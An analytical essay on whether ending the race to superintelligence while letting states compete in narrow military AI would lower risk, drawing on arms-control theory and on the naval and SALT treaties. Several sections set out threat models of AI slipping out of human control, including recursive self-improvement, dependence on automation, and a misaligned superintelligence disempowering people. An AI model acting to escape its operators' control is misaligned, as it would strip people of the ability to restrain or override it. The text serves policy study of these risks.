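# Redirecting AI rivalry into narrow military systems: lesser risk or new danger?

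## The proposal and the two races it compares

Redirection is a method of arms control in which states close one kind of arms competition and leave another open (the permitted race), so that rivals compete there instead. Since 2024, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed plans that would have this effect. Governments would stop the race to build AI that can do nearly everything a person can, but armed forces and security services could keep developing AI for particular jobs, such as flying drones, choosing targets, breaking into computer networks or recognising faces in a crowd.

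Supporters see a race to build better drones as bad but familiar, and less dangerous than a race to build the most general AI, which could end with nobody in control of the winner's machine. Moving the rivalry onto drones then looks like a success, at least to anyone who shares Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's view that arms control should make war less likely and less destructive. Critics reply that the race the deal permits has its own dangers. Automated weapons could widen a war before anyone can stop them, a government could use surveillance to entrench itself, and the money and skill that go into military AI could speed up development of the general systems that the deal is meant to hold back.

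### What the terms mean

A narrow AI is a system built for one domain or task, such as drone software that picks out a tank in the camera image and steers the drone towards it. The software may do this better than any human pilot, but it cannot draft an order, plan a supply route or design its own replacement. A general agent is an AI that can plan and act on its own across most kinds of work. If told to shut down an enemy's air defences, a hypothetical military agent of this kind would study the radar network, write the intrusion code, assign the drones, and change the plan when part of it failed.

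Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Most of the authors also discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which at least matches people across those tasks, and they expect it to lead to superintelligence.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims that their operators can no longer predict, restrain or override. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe three ways this could happen. Someone could deliberately release a capable agent without safeguards. AI that carries out AI research could improve faster than its developers can protect themselves. Or armies and companies could come to depend so heavily on automation that people keep only a nominal say. This dependence could develop without superintelligence. A government could not easily take AI out of its forces once its rivals had automated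 theirs, because its weaker army would lose. The permitted race therefore carries at least part of the risk of losing control, and a ban on superintelligence would not remove that part.

The central term in these proposals, "tool AI", has two definitions. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, defines it as AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. Aguirre (2025), in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, defines it by how autonomy, generality and capability combine. A bidding program at an auction is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is very capable but narrow. Aguirre would forbid only systems that have all three properties in full, and says that systems with two of them carry more risk and need major efforts to manage. A drone swarm that finds and attacks targets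 without a pilot would be autonomous and capable but not general, so Aguirre would not ban it but would count it among these riskier systems.

Tool AI and narrow AI overlap but are not the same. A language model that only answers questions can be both general and a tool. A narrow weapon that its crew cannot call back is not a tool by Tegmark's definition, even if its software is simple.

### An arms race and a "suicide race"

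Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued against what its supporters call the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies develops AI quickly, keeps advanced chips from its rivals and uses the lead to gain military superiority. He expects the plan to guarantee that China races too, and that both sides cut corners on safety. He distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one wins. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he expects developers to reach AGI before they know how to control it.

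Whether that label fits depends on how likely a loss of control is and how its damage compares with the value of success. Let *p* be the chance that the first state to build AGI loses control of it, *V* the value to that state of an AGI it controls, and *D* the damage if it loses control. Winning is then worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*. If *D* is ten times *V*, winning becomes a loss once *p* passes one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. So Tegmark's argument holds without certain disaster, as long as *D* is large and *p* is not small. But this calculation leaves out the harm of a rival winning. A leader who thinks that would be as bad as losing control will race anyway, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and expect that some officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

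Tegmark proposes that states go "full steam ahead" with every AI tool that meets national safety standards. AGI would stay off the market until its makers could give quantitative guarantees of control, much as a drug stays off the market until regulators approve it. He mentions military AI in one sentence, in a list of things that tool AI can do. Today's military AI is tool AI, he writes, "because military leadership does not want to lose control of its technology". But wanting control does not guarantee it, and commanders sometimes shell their own troops without meaning to. Tegmark models his regulation on the American agencies that oversee drugs, aircraft and food, and does not say who would license a weapon. His plan allows military AI because he classes it as a tool, not because he wants states to compete in it, and he has separately supported a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.

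Aguirre makes a smaller, conditional concession. He argues that a state that gives up AGI does not weaken its security, because a race between the United States and China only settles "which nation superintelligence gets first". Instead of a Manhattan Project for AGI, he proposes an Apollo project for controllable systems. It would fund security mechanisms built into chips, mathematical proofs that a system has features such as an off-switch, verifiably secure software, and scientific research with AI. None of these is a weapon. He accepts that armies may build AI into weapons and command systems, but says that such AI must be trustworthy and secure, "which current AI simply is not". This is hard to reconcile with Tegmark's claim, because if Aguirre is right about the state of the technology, some military AI may already fail the test of control that defines tool AI.

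Beall, a former Pentagon official, is much more willing to see the military competition go ahead. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Beall (2025) says the United States is in two races, one with China for economic and military supremacy and one towards superintelligence, which he describes as humanity against time and against its own creations. He says the United States must "dominate the first" without causing disaster in the second. He wants tighter export controls, faster work on missile defence and a Defense Department that is "twice as lethal at half the cost". He also wants a grand bargain with Beijing, in the form of an AGI treaty that "channels competition away from mutual destruction".

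Beall's aim is to redirect the rivalry. But his own list of the dangers of advanced AI includes robots that decide by themselves whom to kill, cyber weapons that evolve quickly, and overnight drone attacks on a country's leaders. A state could pursue all of these in the name of military supremacy, and Beall does not say whether his treaty would cover them.

### Sabotage as the barrier

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence, rather than a treaty, to hold back superintelligence. They argue that armed forces want the same hazardous capabilities that a pause would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. Under deterrence, a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance can spy on the project, covertly corrupt its training runs, openly attack its data centres through their computers or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb them.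 Each side knows this, so neither dares to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

Alongside deterrence, they want states to compete. They write that superpowers "can channel their competition into other arenas", such as chip production for economic strength and drone manufacturing for military power. The sentence comes in a discussion of secrecy, where they argue that no superpower can keep its AI models safe from another superpower's spies. They too want to redirect rivalry, but away from the attempt to be the only state with capable AI. Besides drones, they urge armed forces to bring AI into command systems and cyber offence.

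Cyber offence is one of the fields in which states compete under this plan, and it is also the weapon that deters them from building superintelligence. The plan calls for governments to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects. A limit on military hacking would weaken the deterrent, so the plan gives states a reason to keep this part of the permitted race going.

The three authors acknowledge the risk of flash escalation, in which interacting automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. They compare it to the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. They also expect that officers who supervise fast systems may end up clicking "accept, accept, accept". They propose keeping explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, requiring less of it in smaller engagements, and using crisis hotlines for incidents involving drones.

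Some of the possible "superweapons" the paper lists pose a graver danger. They would find submarines in a "transparent ocean" or locate mobile missile launchers. Either ability would threaten a country's second-strike force, the nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate, on which mutual deterrence depends. The paper attributes such weapons to advanced AI in general but does not specify how general that AI would have to be. If a narrow system for analyzing sonar data were enough to find submarines, a ban on superintelligence would not remove the threat.

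### What a draft treaty leaves open

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, published the most detailed of the proposals in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, the proposal limits computation instead, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

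| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; approved techniques only; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years. Any larger cluster would have to be in a monitored facility. The upper limit is less computation than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would bar developers from repeating work they have already done.

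The exemptions cover narrow applications. The coalition's technical body could authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, though the United States and China could each veto the decision. The draft restricts research on general capabilities and better AI chips, but permits and encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling and "robotics for specific tasks".

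The draft names no military systems among its exemptions or bans. The word "military" appears mainly in notes on data centres that armed forces may not want outsiders to monitor, and in the article that lets states use force against AI hardware. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, gives medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation as examples of permitted research, but does not mention weapons there.

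The rules would still affect weapons, but unevenly. An army could train a small drone-guidance model using less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. To train a larger model, it would have to open its code and data to the coalition's staff and get approval from inspectors of both powers. Neither the Pentagon nor the Chinese military seems likely to show a targeting system to the other side's officials, so armies would have good reason to stay with small models, adapt existing ones, or press for an exemption.

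A race in narrow weapons is thus an unplanned result of MIRI's draft treaty, which would block superintelligence but still permit that race. Scher and colleagues touch on the permitted race directly only in an appendix on how states might approach such a treaty in stages. They suggest that the United States and China begin by pledging not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and they call the whole sequence hypothetical.

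The authors put superintelligence first because they think humanity could not recover from a misaligned one, with goals that conflict with human interests and enough capability to disempower people permanently. More capable AI tools could wreck economies, set off wars by undermining deterrence, help attackers make biological weapons, and give a few people extreme power through surveillance and policing. The authors write that these could be "unprecedented catastrophes" but that humanity "can probably survive them". They give no calculation to support this. The claim also separates extinction from everything else, so a nuclear war that killed a billion people would count as survivable.

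### Four questions for the evidence

Calling the permitted race "probably" survivable is too vague for a comparison used to decide policy. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent. An estimate for narrow military AI would have to cover war, accident and repression, and give the likelihood of each and the number of people it could harm.

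States may struggle to govern a race in narrow military AI. They cannot use a limit on computation to separate weapons from medical scanners, and if they promise to keep a human in charge of serious attacks, rivals may have no way to observe whether they follow those procedures. The plans by Tegmark, Beall and Aguirre contain no specific international limit on military AI.

Separability is the degree to which the permitted race can proceed without advancing general agents. MIRI's exemptions depend on it, because they allow application-specific research only if it does not advance general capabilities. Work on a camera that recognises tanks probably meets that condition, but work on a system that plans campaigns or breaks into foreign networks on its own may not.

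The proposals differ on how long the arrangement should last. Tegmark thinks AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for, while Hendrycks and colleagues say that their standoff "is not meant to persist for decades". The MIRI draft has no end date, but a state could leave with twelve months' notice if it first gave up its large chip clusters. Technical progress would weaken any fixed limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without a permit. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as computation, so it matters whether military laboratories would comply.

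## What arms-control theory says about redirecting a race

The view that redirecting an arms race into safer areas counts as a success goes back to American strategists who rethought arms control around 1960. Thomas Schelling, then an economist at Harvard, and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote the standard text on arms control, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Michael Krepon reprints their definition in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) and considers it the most widely used. Schelling and Halperin thought that enemies share some military interests even while they compete: avoiding a war that neither side intends, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of any war that breaks out.

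States can pursue all three aims of arms control without giving up any weapons. They make an unintended war less likely if they hide their missiles well enough that neither side needs to fire quickly. They reduce the risks of competition if they tell each other what they are building. They limit the violence of a war if both sides avoid using certain weapons or attacking certain targets. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) complained that officials spoke of armaments as if they could only go up or down. He thought it was an open question whether rivals should negotiate for more arms, fewer arms, different arms, or new arrangements for the arms they already had.

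His example of different arms was the missile submarine. A submarine at sea can survive a surprise attack, so its crew does not have to fire on an ambiguous warning. Its missiles at that time were also less accurate than land-based ones, and so less able to destroy the other side's missiles. If both sides moved their weapons to sea, both would be safer, even if neither had fewer warheads. The Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, which argues against a freeze on nuclear weapons, similarly holds that the change from bombers to missiles in the 1960s made the world safer, because those missiles were less vulnerable and less prone to accidents.

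Deep cuts in arsenals could even do harm. A state that secretly builds ten missiles gains little against a rival with a thousand, but a great deal against a rival with five. Schelling therefore warned that an arms race might be more violent if it started from a low level.

### How a weapon can start a war

Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), explains why these strategists cared so much about the type of weapon. If striking first brings a large advantage, a peaceful state may attack because it expects to be attacked. Its rival can see this and has the same reason to attack first.

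Suppose a state values continued peace at *P*, striking first at *F* and being struck first at *S*, and thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival is about to attack. Striking first looks better when *F* > *qS* + (1 − *q*)*P*, or equivalently when *q* > (*P* − *F*)/(*P* − *S*). If peace is worth 0, being struck first −100 and striking first −60, the state attacks when it thinks a rival attack is more than 60 per cent likely. If the rival puts its missiles on submarines that can survive a first strike and retaliate, striking first might be worth −95, which raises the threshold to 95 per cent. If a new sensor can then find the submarines, striking first might be worth −20, and the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

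Jervis objects that the usual analysis compares *F* with *S* and neglects *P*. A state that expects to do badly in peacetime has less to lose from war. If *P* falls to −10 in the last example, the threshold drops to about 11 per cent. A state falling behind in a race may therefore become dangerous even if its rival has no plan to attack.

### The argument for leaving a race open

The case for redirection assumes that distrustful rivals will go on competing. Schelling thought they could still cooperate, since their common interest in avoiding war does not depend on good faith. Some competitions make war more likely or more destructive than others. If rivals end the most dangerous competition and move their effort to a less dangerous one, both gain, even if they spend as much as before.

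Arms Control Wonk reprints a definition by Donald Brennan, who edited another influential book on arms control in 1961. By that definition, arms control should reduce the hazards of existing policy by more than the risk that the controls themselves add. Applied to AI, redirection succeeds if it reduces the expected harm from general agents by more than it increases the expected harm from narrow military AI. Only the harm that the deal adds counts against it, such as harm that results when states move money and engineers into weapons. Armies will build drones and targeting systems with or without a treaty on superintelligence.

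Whether redirection is the lesser risk also depends on the alternative. Schelling called stable deterrence "a poor second best" to a peaceful, disarmed world, but attractive compared with the prospect of war. Similarly, redirection can be better than racing in both general and military AI but worse than restraining both. Some of the disagreement between its supporters and critics arises because they compare it with different alternatives.

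Schelling and Halperin accepted a similar trade. In a passage that Jervis quotes, they grant that local wars might become more likely if states no longer feared that such wars would grow into total war. They thought this could be worth accepting for more certainty that a local war would stay local. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. The less likely total war seems, the freer states may feel to fight smaller wars. A supporter of redirection could likewise accept more drone warfare in return for a lower risk of superintelligence. But that trade would be worthwhile only if a drone war could not easily become a nuclear war, and Jervis points out that violence at one level can lead to violence at another. During the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes.

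States might also refuse to close the general race unless they could still arm themselves in other ways. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the choice between racing and holding back as a game. After they take account of the extra dangers of a race, the payoffs are these:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 for each | 0 for the state, 4 for the rival |
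| State races | 4 for the state, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

The payoffs only rank the outcomes. Both states would prefer mutual restraint, at 3 each, to a mutual race, at 1 each, yet each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Strong conventional forces might change this. If drones and cyber weapons protected a state that held back, its payoff against a racing rival might rise from 0 to 2. It would then have no reason to answer a race with a race. It could still be tempted to race alone, which is worth 4 rather than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a deal to hold back would also need inspections or a threat of sabotage.

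This argument fails if the first state with AGI can overpower everyone else at once, since drones would then protect nobody. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. They cite the view that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and that AI progress may not quickly lead to dominance.

### Three schools, three verdicts

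People who disagree about the causes of war will also disagree about whether redirection works. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, divides arms-control thinking into three schools, which respectively seek disarmament, stability and advantage.

Supporters of disarmament blame war on arms makers, military institutions and the attitudes they promote. They want agreements to shrink these organisations as well as their arsenals. Redirection would keep the same contractors in business and might bring them more money, so this school would call it a failure. Its members accept partial measures as steps towards something larger. Many of them praised the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, although it removed only land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They might support a ban on superintelligence if limits on weapons followed it, but the plans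 by Tegmark, Aguirre and Beall include no such second step.

The stability school, which includes Schelling and Halperin, sees danger in weapons that reward a first strike. It would approve of a race to build defences against drones and object to a race to find submarines. But many weapons can either discourage or reward a first strike. A navy could use the same sonar software to hide its own submarines and to hunt the enemy's. Schelling expected such judgments to become outdated quickly. A satellite that both sides welcomed because it gave warning of an attack might turn out, a year later, to help an attacker choose targets.

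The advantage school thinks that some states are more aggressive than others and that peace depends on keeping them weaker. On this view, a state uses a treaty to slow a rival down or to push the competition into fields where the state itself is stronger. The stronger side can drop the treaty when conditions change. The purpose of the agreement is then the race it permits, and the side that expects to win that race has a reason to propose the agreement.

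### How the United States used the open race

American governments repeatedly redirected the arms race during the Cold War, according to Maurer's *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018). They limited the weapons in which the Soviet Union was strong and raced in those where the United States was strong.

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was rapidly developing defences against ballistic missiles, while the US Congress was reluctant to fund American ones. In August 1969 the first phase of an American system passed the Senate only on the vice-president's casting vote. The Defense Department then supported a treaty that would limit Soviet defences to the level Congress was willing to fund. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each side two sites, later reduced to one. It also permitted further testing and research and let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were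 at stake. As Maurer shows, officials who wanted an American advantage had insisted on these provisions so that the United States could resume the race later.

The INF Treaty did not limit missiles on ships and aircraft, where the United States had better technology and more useful allies. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) required the Soviet Union to dismantle half of its heavy intercontinental missiles. The United States had no such missiles and remained free to make its smaller ones more accurate.

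Maurer considers this practice a mixed success worth imitating, and recommends that American leaders ask how limits on AI and cyber weapons could serve their competitive advantage. Schelling, one of the founders of arms-control theory, was much more pessimistic. He thought the competition in quality that the treaties left open was undoing their main benefit. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) recounts his 1985 complaint that arms control had "gone off the tracks". Negotiators had argued about numbers while missiles became faster, more accurate and quicker to launch, which made a disarming first strike more feasible.

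Cameron adds that improvements to American weapons reassured allies and sceptics at home that the United States could still defend its interests under the treaties, so governments may have had little choice but to allow them. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground tests, which the treaty still allowed. Allowing some competition may be necessary to get a treaty accepted, even if it later weakens what the treaty achieves.

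The logic of advantage may work against redirection for AI. Péczeli (2024) notes in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* that the United States has a marked lead in making advanced semiconductors. A ban on general agents would end the competition in which that lead matters most, while competition in drones depends more on mass-producing cheap machines. Washington would be giving up a strength, the reverse of its Cold War practice, which would make sense only if it valued protection from loss of control more than the lost advantage. A government that signed for advantage would also be an unreliable treaty partner, because it would plan to leave when its position improved, as the one-year exit clause in MIRI's draft would allow.

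### Fear, haste and nuclear forces

Even if neither side wants an advantage, the permitted race can make both less secure. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. The second state arms in response, the first sees its fears confirmed, and both end up worse off. For example, a government might buy a drone swarm to defend its coast, but its neighbour would see a force that could attack an airfield overnight.

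Information about the other side's forces can stop the spiral. Schelling imagined two states that each feel safe as long as the enemy has no more than twice as many missiles. Both can stop at a modest number if they can count each other's missiles, but otherwise each builds against its worst estimate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI cannot be counted like aircraft or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. An inspector could count drones in a hangar without learning that a software update had made them twice as effective. Both sides might then overestimate their chances of winning and go to war.

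Jervis finds it hard to name a single war that both sides would have wished to undo immediately after it started, which is a reason not to overstate the role of such spirals in causing war. Most wars come from conflicts over territory, power or ideology, which arms control cannot settle. This weakens both the claim that a drone race would cause a war by itself and the claim that ending a race would bring peace.

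A race also discourages testing, which takes time, because it rewards whoever deploys first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. They are writing about AGI, but the point applies equally to a targeting program that an army rushes into service. However, commanders can usually withdraw a faulty targeting program after it has killed the wrong people, whereas it may be impossible for anyone to withdraw a superintelligence. This favours redirection, as long as the faulty program has no connection to nuclear weapons.

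The same two authors call nuclear instability an underrepresented AI risk and describe three ways it could arise. Swarms of autonomous weapons could strike nuclear weapons and command centres directly, or could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim responded with force. AI could help to locate missiles and submarines, and even a false belief that it had done so could push a state towards putting its nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert. AI advice could also shorten decision times so much that leaders had no chance to use a hotline. They acknowledge that AI might instead make decisions more reliable.

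A ban on superintelligence could leave all of these dangers in place, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the race to AGI makes them worse. Armed forces could use general systems directly, or scientists could use them to speed up work on narrow weapons. The race also leaves governments less time to calm a crisis or negotiate.

This partly supports redirection. If general AI is speeding up military AI, then closing the general race also slows the permitted military race, and the added harm *N* could even be negative. But the paper also predicts that an arms race in autonomous weapons, which redirection would allow, would raise tension and make cooperation less likely. It does not estimate which effect is larger.

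### Which dangers would redirection remove?

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival could win, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of the AI. They do not assess redirection, but their list is useful for evaluating it.

If nobody builds superintelligence, no state can be overtaken in building it, but a state could still fall behind in military AI. It would probably fall behind more slowly and have time to respond, because drones do not design their own successors. The original danger would return if one side cheated on the ban and the other found out late.

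Redirection would reduce the danger of war but not remove it. It would take away the main reason for a preventive attack, the fear that a rival's AI has begun to improve itself and will soon give that rival a decisive lead. Automation, short decision times and uncertainty about who is stronger would remain. Rendall and colleagues worry in particular that weaker states that are losing ground may hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A state losing the permitted race could be tempted to do the same.

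Loss of control is the danger that redirection addresses best. A race shortens the time for safety research, encourages secrecy and tempts developers to loosen restraints. A ban that held would end these pressures on the development of the most capable systems. But better algorithms would gradually weaken the ban, as Rendall and colleagues also expect, and armies could still come to depend on automation.

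The proposals may also overstate how much of a general race there is to redirect. Rendall and colleagues do not think that China is clearly racing towards superintelligence, and they fear that American talk of a race could provoke one. An agreement to compete in weapons instead might strengthen the same sense of rivalry. Rendall and colleagues themselves suggest trying to "channel" AI development towards forms that help defenders, but they say that whether this is possible needs more research. They also want governments to share what they learn about safety, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

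### When theory would call it a success

Whether redirecting the race reduces danger depends first on whether the permitted race has limits of its own. Péczeli argues that arms control should manage competition in new technologies by restricting their most destabilising uses, without trying to stop their development. States could promise not to hack each other's nuclear command systems, for instance, and deter violations by threatening to respond in kind. Such promises are hard to verify, and she sees too little trust and political will among the major powers to make them work now. But they would protect second-strike forces, which the stability school cares about most. Her approach suits drones and cyber weapons better than superintelligence, because a limit on use comes too late if the danger begins when a developer builds the system.

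Both sides must also be able to tell where permitted competition ends. Schelling found that unwritten limits last when they are simple and mark a difference in kind, such as the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP marks a difference of degree, and nothing visible happens when a training run crosses it. Such a limit can work in a written treaty with inspectors, but probably not as a tacit understanding.

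The last condition is that neither side believes the permitted race is ruining its future, because a side that believes this may prefer war to waiting. If these conditions hold, and the permitted race adds less harm than the ban removes, the stability school should count redirection as a success even if both arsenals grow. This conclusion assumes that the permitted race does not itself produce general agents.

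## What earlier treaties did to the competition they left open

Past treaties offer a rough check on the theory. For each of four agreements signed between 1919 and 1972, the relevant questions are what the treaty restricted, where the effort went instead, whether the new competition was less dangerous, and whether states later limited that competition too.

### The Washington Naval Treaty and the cruisers

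After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan began to build bigger capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that formed the core of a fleet. By November 1921 the three navies had ordered or started 37 of them, with guns of 16 or 18 inches. At a conference in Washington they agreed with France and Italy to stop. The treaty, printed in full in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), obliged them to abandon their building programmes, scrap many ships and keep to these limits:

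| Class of ship | Total for Britain and the United States, each | Total for Japan | Total for France and Italy, each | Largest ship | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons | 175,000 tons | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 tons | 81,000 tons | 60,000 tons | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for two ships | 8 inches |
| Other warships | No limit | No limit | No limit | 10,000 tons | 8 inches |

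The treaty ended the race in battleships for more than a decade. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, said that it "absolutely ends" the naval race, but the navies turned to the ships in the bottom row, above all cruisers, which scout for a fleet and protect or attack merchant shipping. Designers treated the upper limit as a target. By the spring of 1926 Britain had built or begun nine cruisers of the maximum size, Japan eight, and France and Italy two each. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) quotes the historian Sadao Asada, who found that the Japanese navy meant its heavy cruisers to be "substitutes" for the battleships it could not have. France and Japan used submarines in the same way, according to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*.

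The best-known statement of the lesson comes from Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations who wrote about the naval treaties in 1971, while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over missiles. In a passage quoted in *The Urge to Compete* (Gray, 1974), Bull says that the treaty "channelled competition into the field of cruisers, destroyers, and submarines" and that all the signatories were laying down cruisers of the maximum size within two years. The second claim is too strong, since the United States had still not laid down its first such cruiser in the spring of 1926.

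Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994) gives a different version of Bull's lesson, in which limits on big-gun ships stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines. Carriers do not quite fit the pattern, because the treaty limited their total tonnage too. But the limit left room for new ships, and each power could convert two hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted capital ships into the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, both of which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The redirection is easy to trace here because the same hulls were used for both kinds of weapon. Carriers proved more powerful than big-gun ships, which few admirals expected in 1922.

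The cruiser competition caused trouble but was less dangerous than the race it replaced. Britain wanted many light cruisers to guard its trade, while the United States wanted heavy ones that could cross the Pacific. A conference at Geneva in 1927 broke down over this disagreement. Congress then authorised fifteen more heavy cruisers, and some journalists and naval planners predicted an Anglo-American war. But neither government wanted to overturn the existing order, and new leaders in both countries settled the dispute despite their admirals' objections.

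The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended limits to the classes that the Washington treaty had left open. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. All three accepted ceilings on light cruisers and destroyers, and each could have 52,700 tons of submarines in total. The treaty also limited nearly all submarines to 2,000 tons each. France and Italy could not agree on cruisers, so these totals did not apply to them.

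The arrangement lasted only a few years. Japan refused to go on accepting a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States, and talks on a new treaty failed in 1936. The historian Stephen Pelz, cited by the U.S. Naval Institute, sees that failure as the start of a naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor. Costlow adds that both countries rearmed slowly because they hoped for more treaties, and quotes a September 1941 document in which the Japanese government warned that the American navy would overtake Japan's within about a year. Jervis's point about states that are falling behind applies here. But the document concerns a lead that Japan gained because Britain and the United States held back, and it does not show that the permitted race in cruisers caused the war. Japan's war in China and its shrinking access to oil and other raw materials mattered more.

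### SALT I and the missile with several warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the treaty on missile defences and a second, five-year agreement on offensive missiles. In the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to start building any more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, this froze the number of underground silos at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet. The agreement also capped submarine launch tubes at 710 American and 950 Soviet. Both sides could still modernise the missiles in their launchers, and according to an official Department of Defense history, neither had to limit its warheads.

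Each government therefore put more warheads on each missile. A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) system allows one missile to release several warheads, each aimed at a different target. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) takes its title from a warning that Gerard Smith, director of the American arms-control agency, gave President Nixon's advisers in the summer of 1969. Smith said that leaving a weapon unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels" and that negotiators might fool themselves into thinking they had accomplished something.

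Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted that outcome because they expected to win the race that stayed open. In June 1972 the White House counted about 5,900 American warheads against 3,700 Soviet ones, although the Soviet Union had more missiles. The lead did not last. Soviet forces began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles.

MIRVs can reward a first strike even if both sides have equal forces. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. Two warheads aimed at the same silo then have a 91 per cent chance (1 − 0.3²) of destroying it.

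| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Each side before the attack | 100 missiles, 100 warheads | 100 missiles, 300 warheads |
| The attacker fires | 100 missiles at 50 silos | 67 missiles at 100 silos |
| The victim has left | About 55 warheads | About 27 warheads |
| The attacker has left | None | 99 warheads |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker disarms itself and leaves more than half of the enemy's force intact, but if each carries three, the attacker ends up with more than three times as many warheads as the enemy.

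More generally, let *m* be the number of warheads on each missile, *k* the number aimed at each silo and *c* the chance that they destroy it. The attacker uses *k* warheads to destroy an average of *cm* enemy warheads, so it gains if *cm* > *k*. This is impossible when *m* is 1, because *c* is at most 1 and *k* is at least 1. Both sides could therefore have built more single-warhead missiles without making such an attack advantageous. On this measure, the Interim Agreement froze the safer part of the offensive competition and left the more dangerous part open. A side that fears such an attack then feels an urge to launch its missiles before they are destroyed, which *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) sums up as "use them or lose them".

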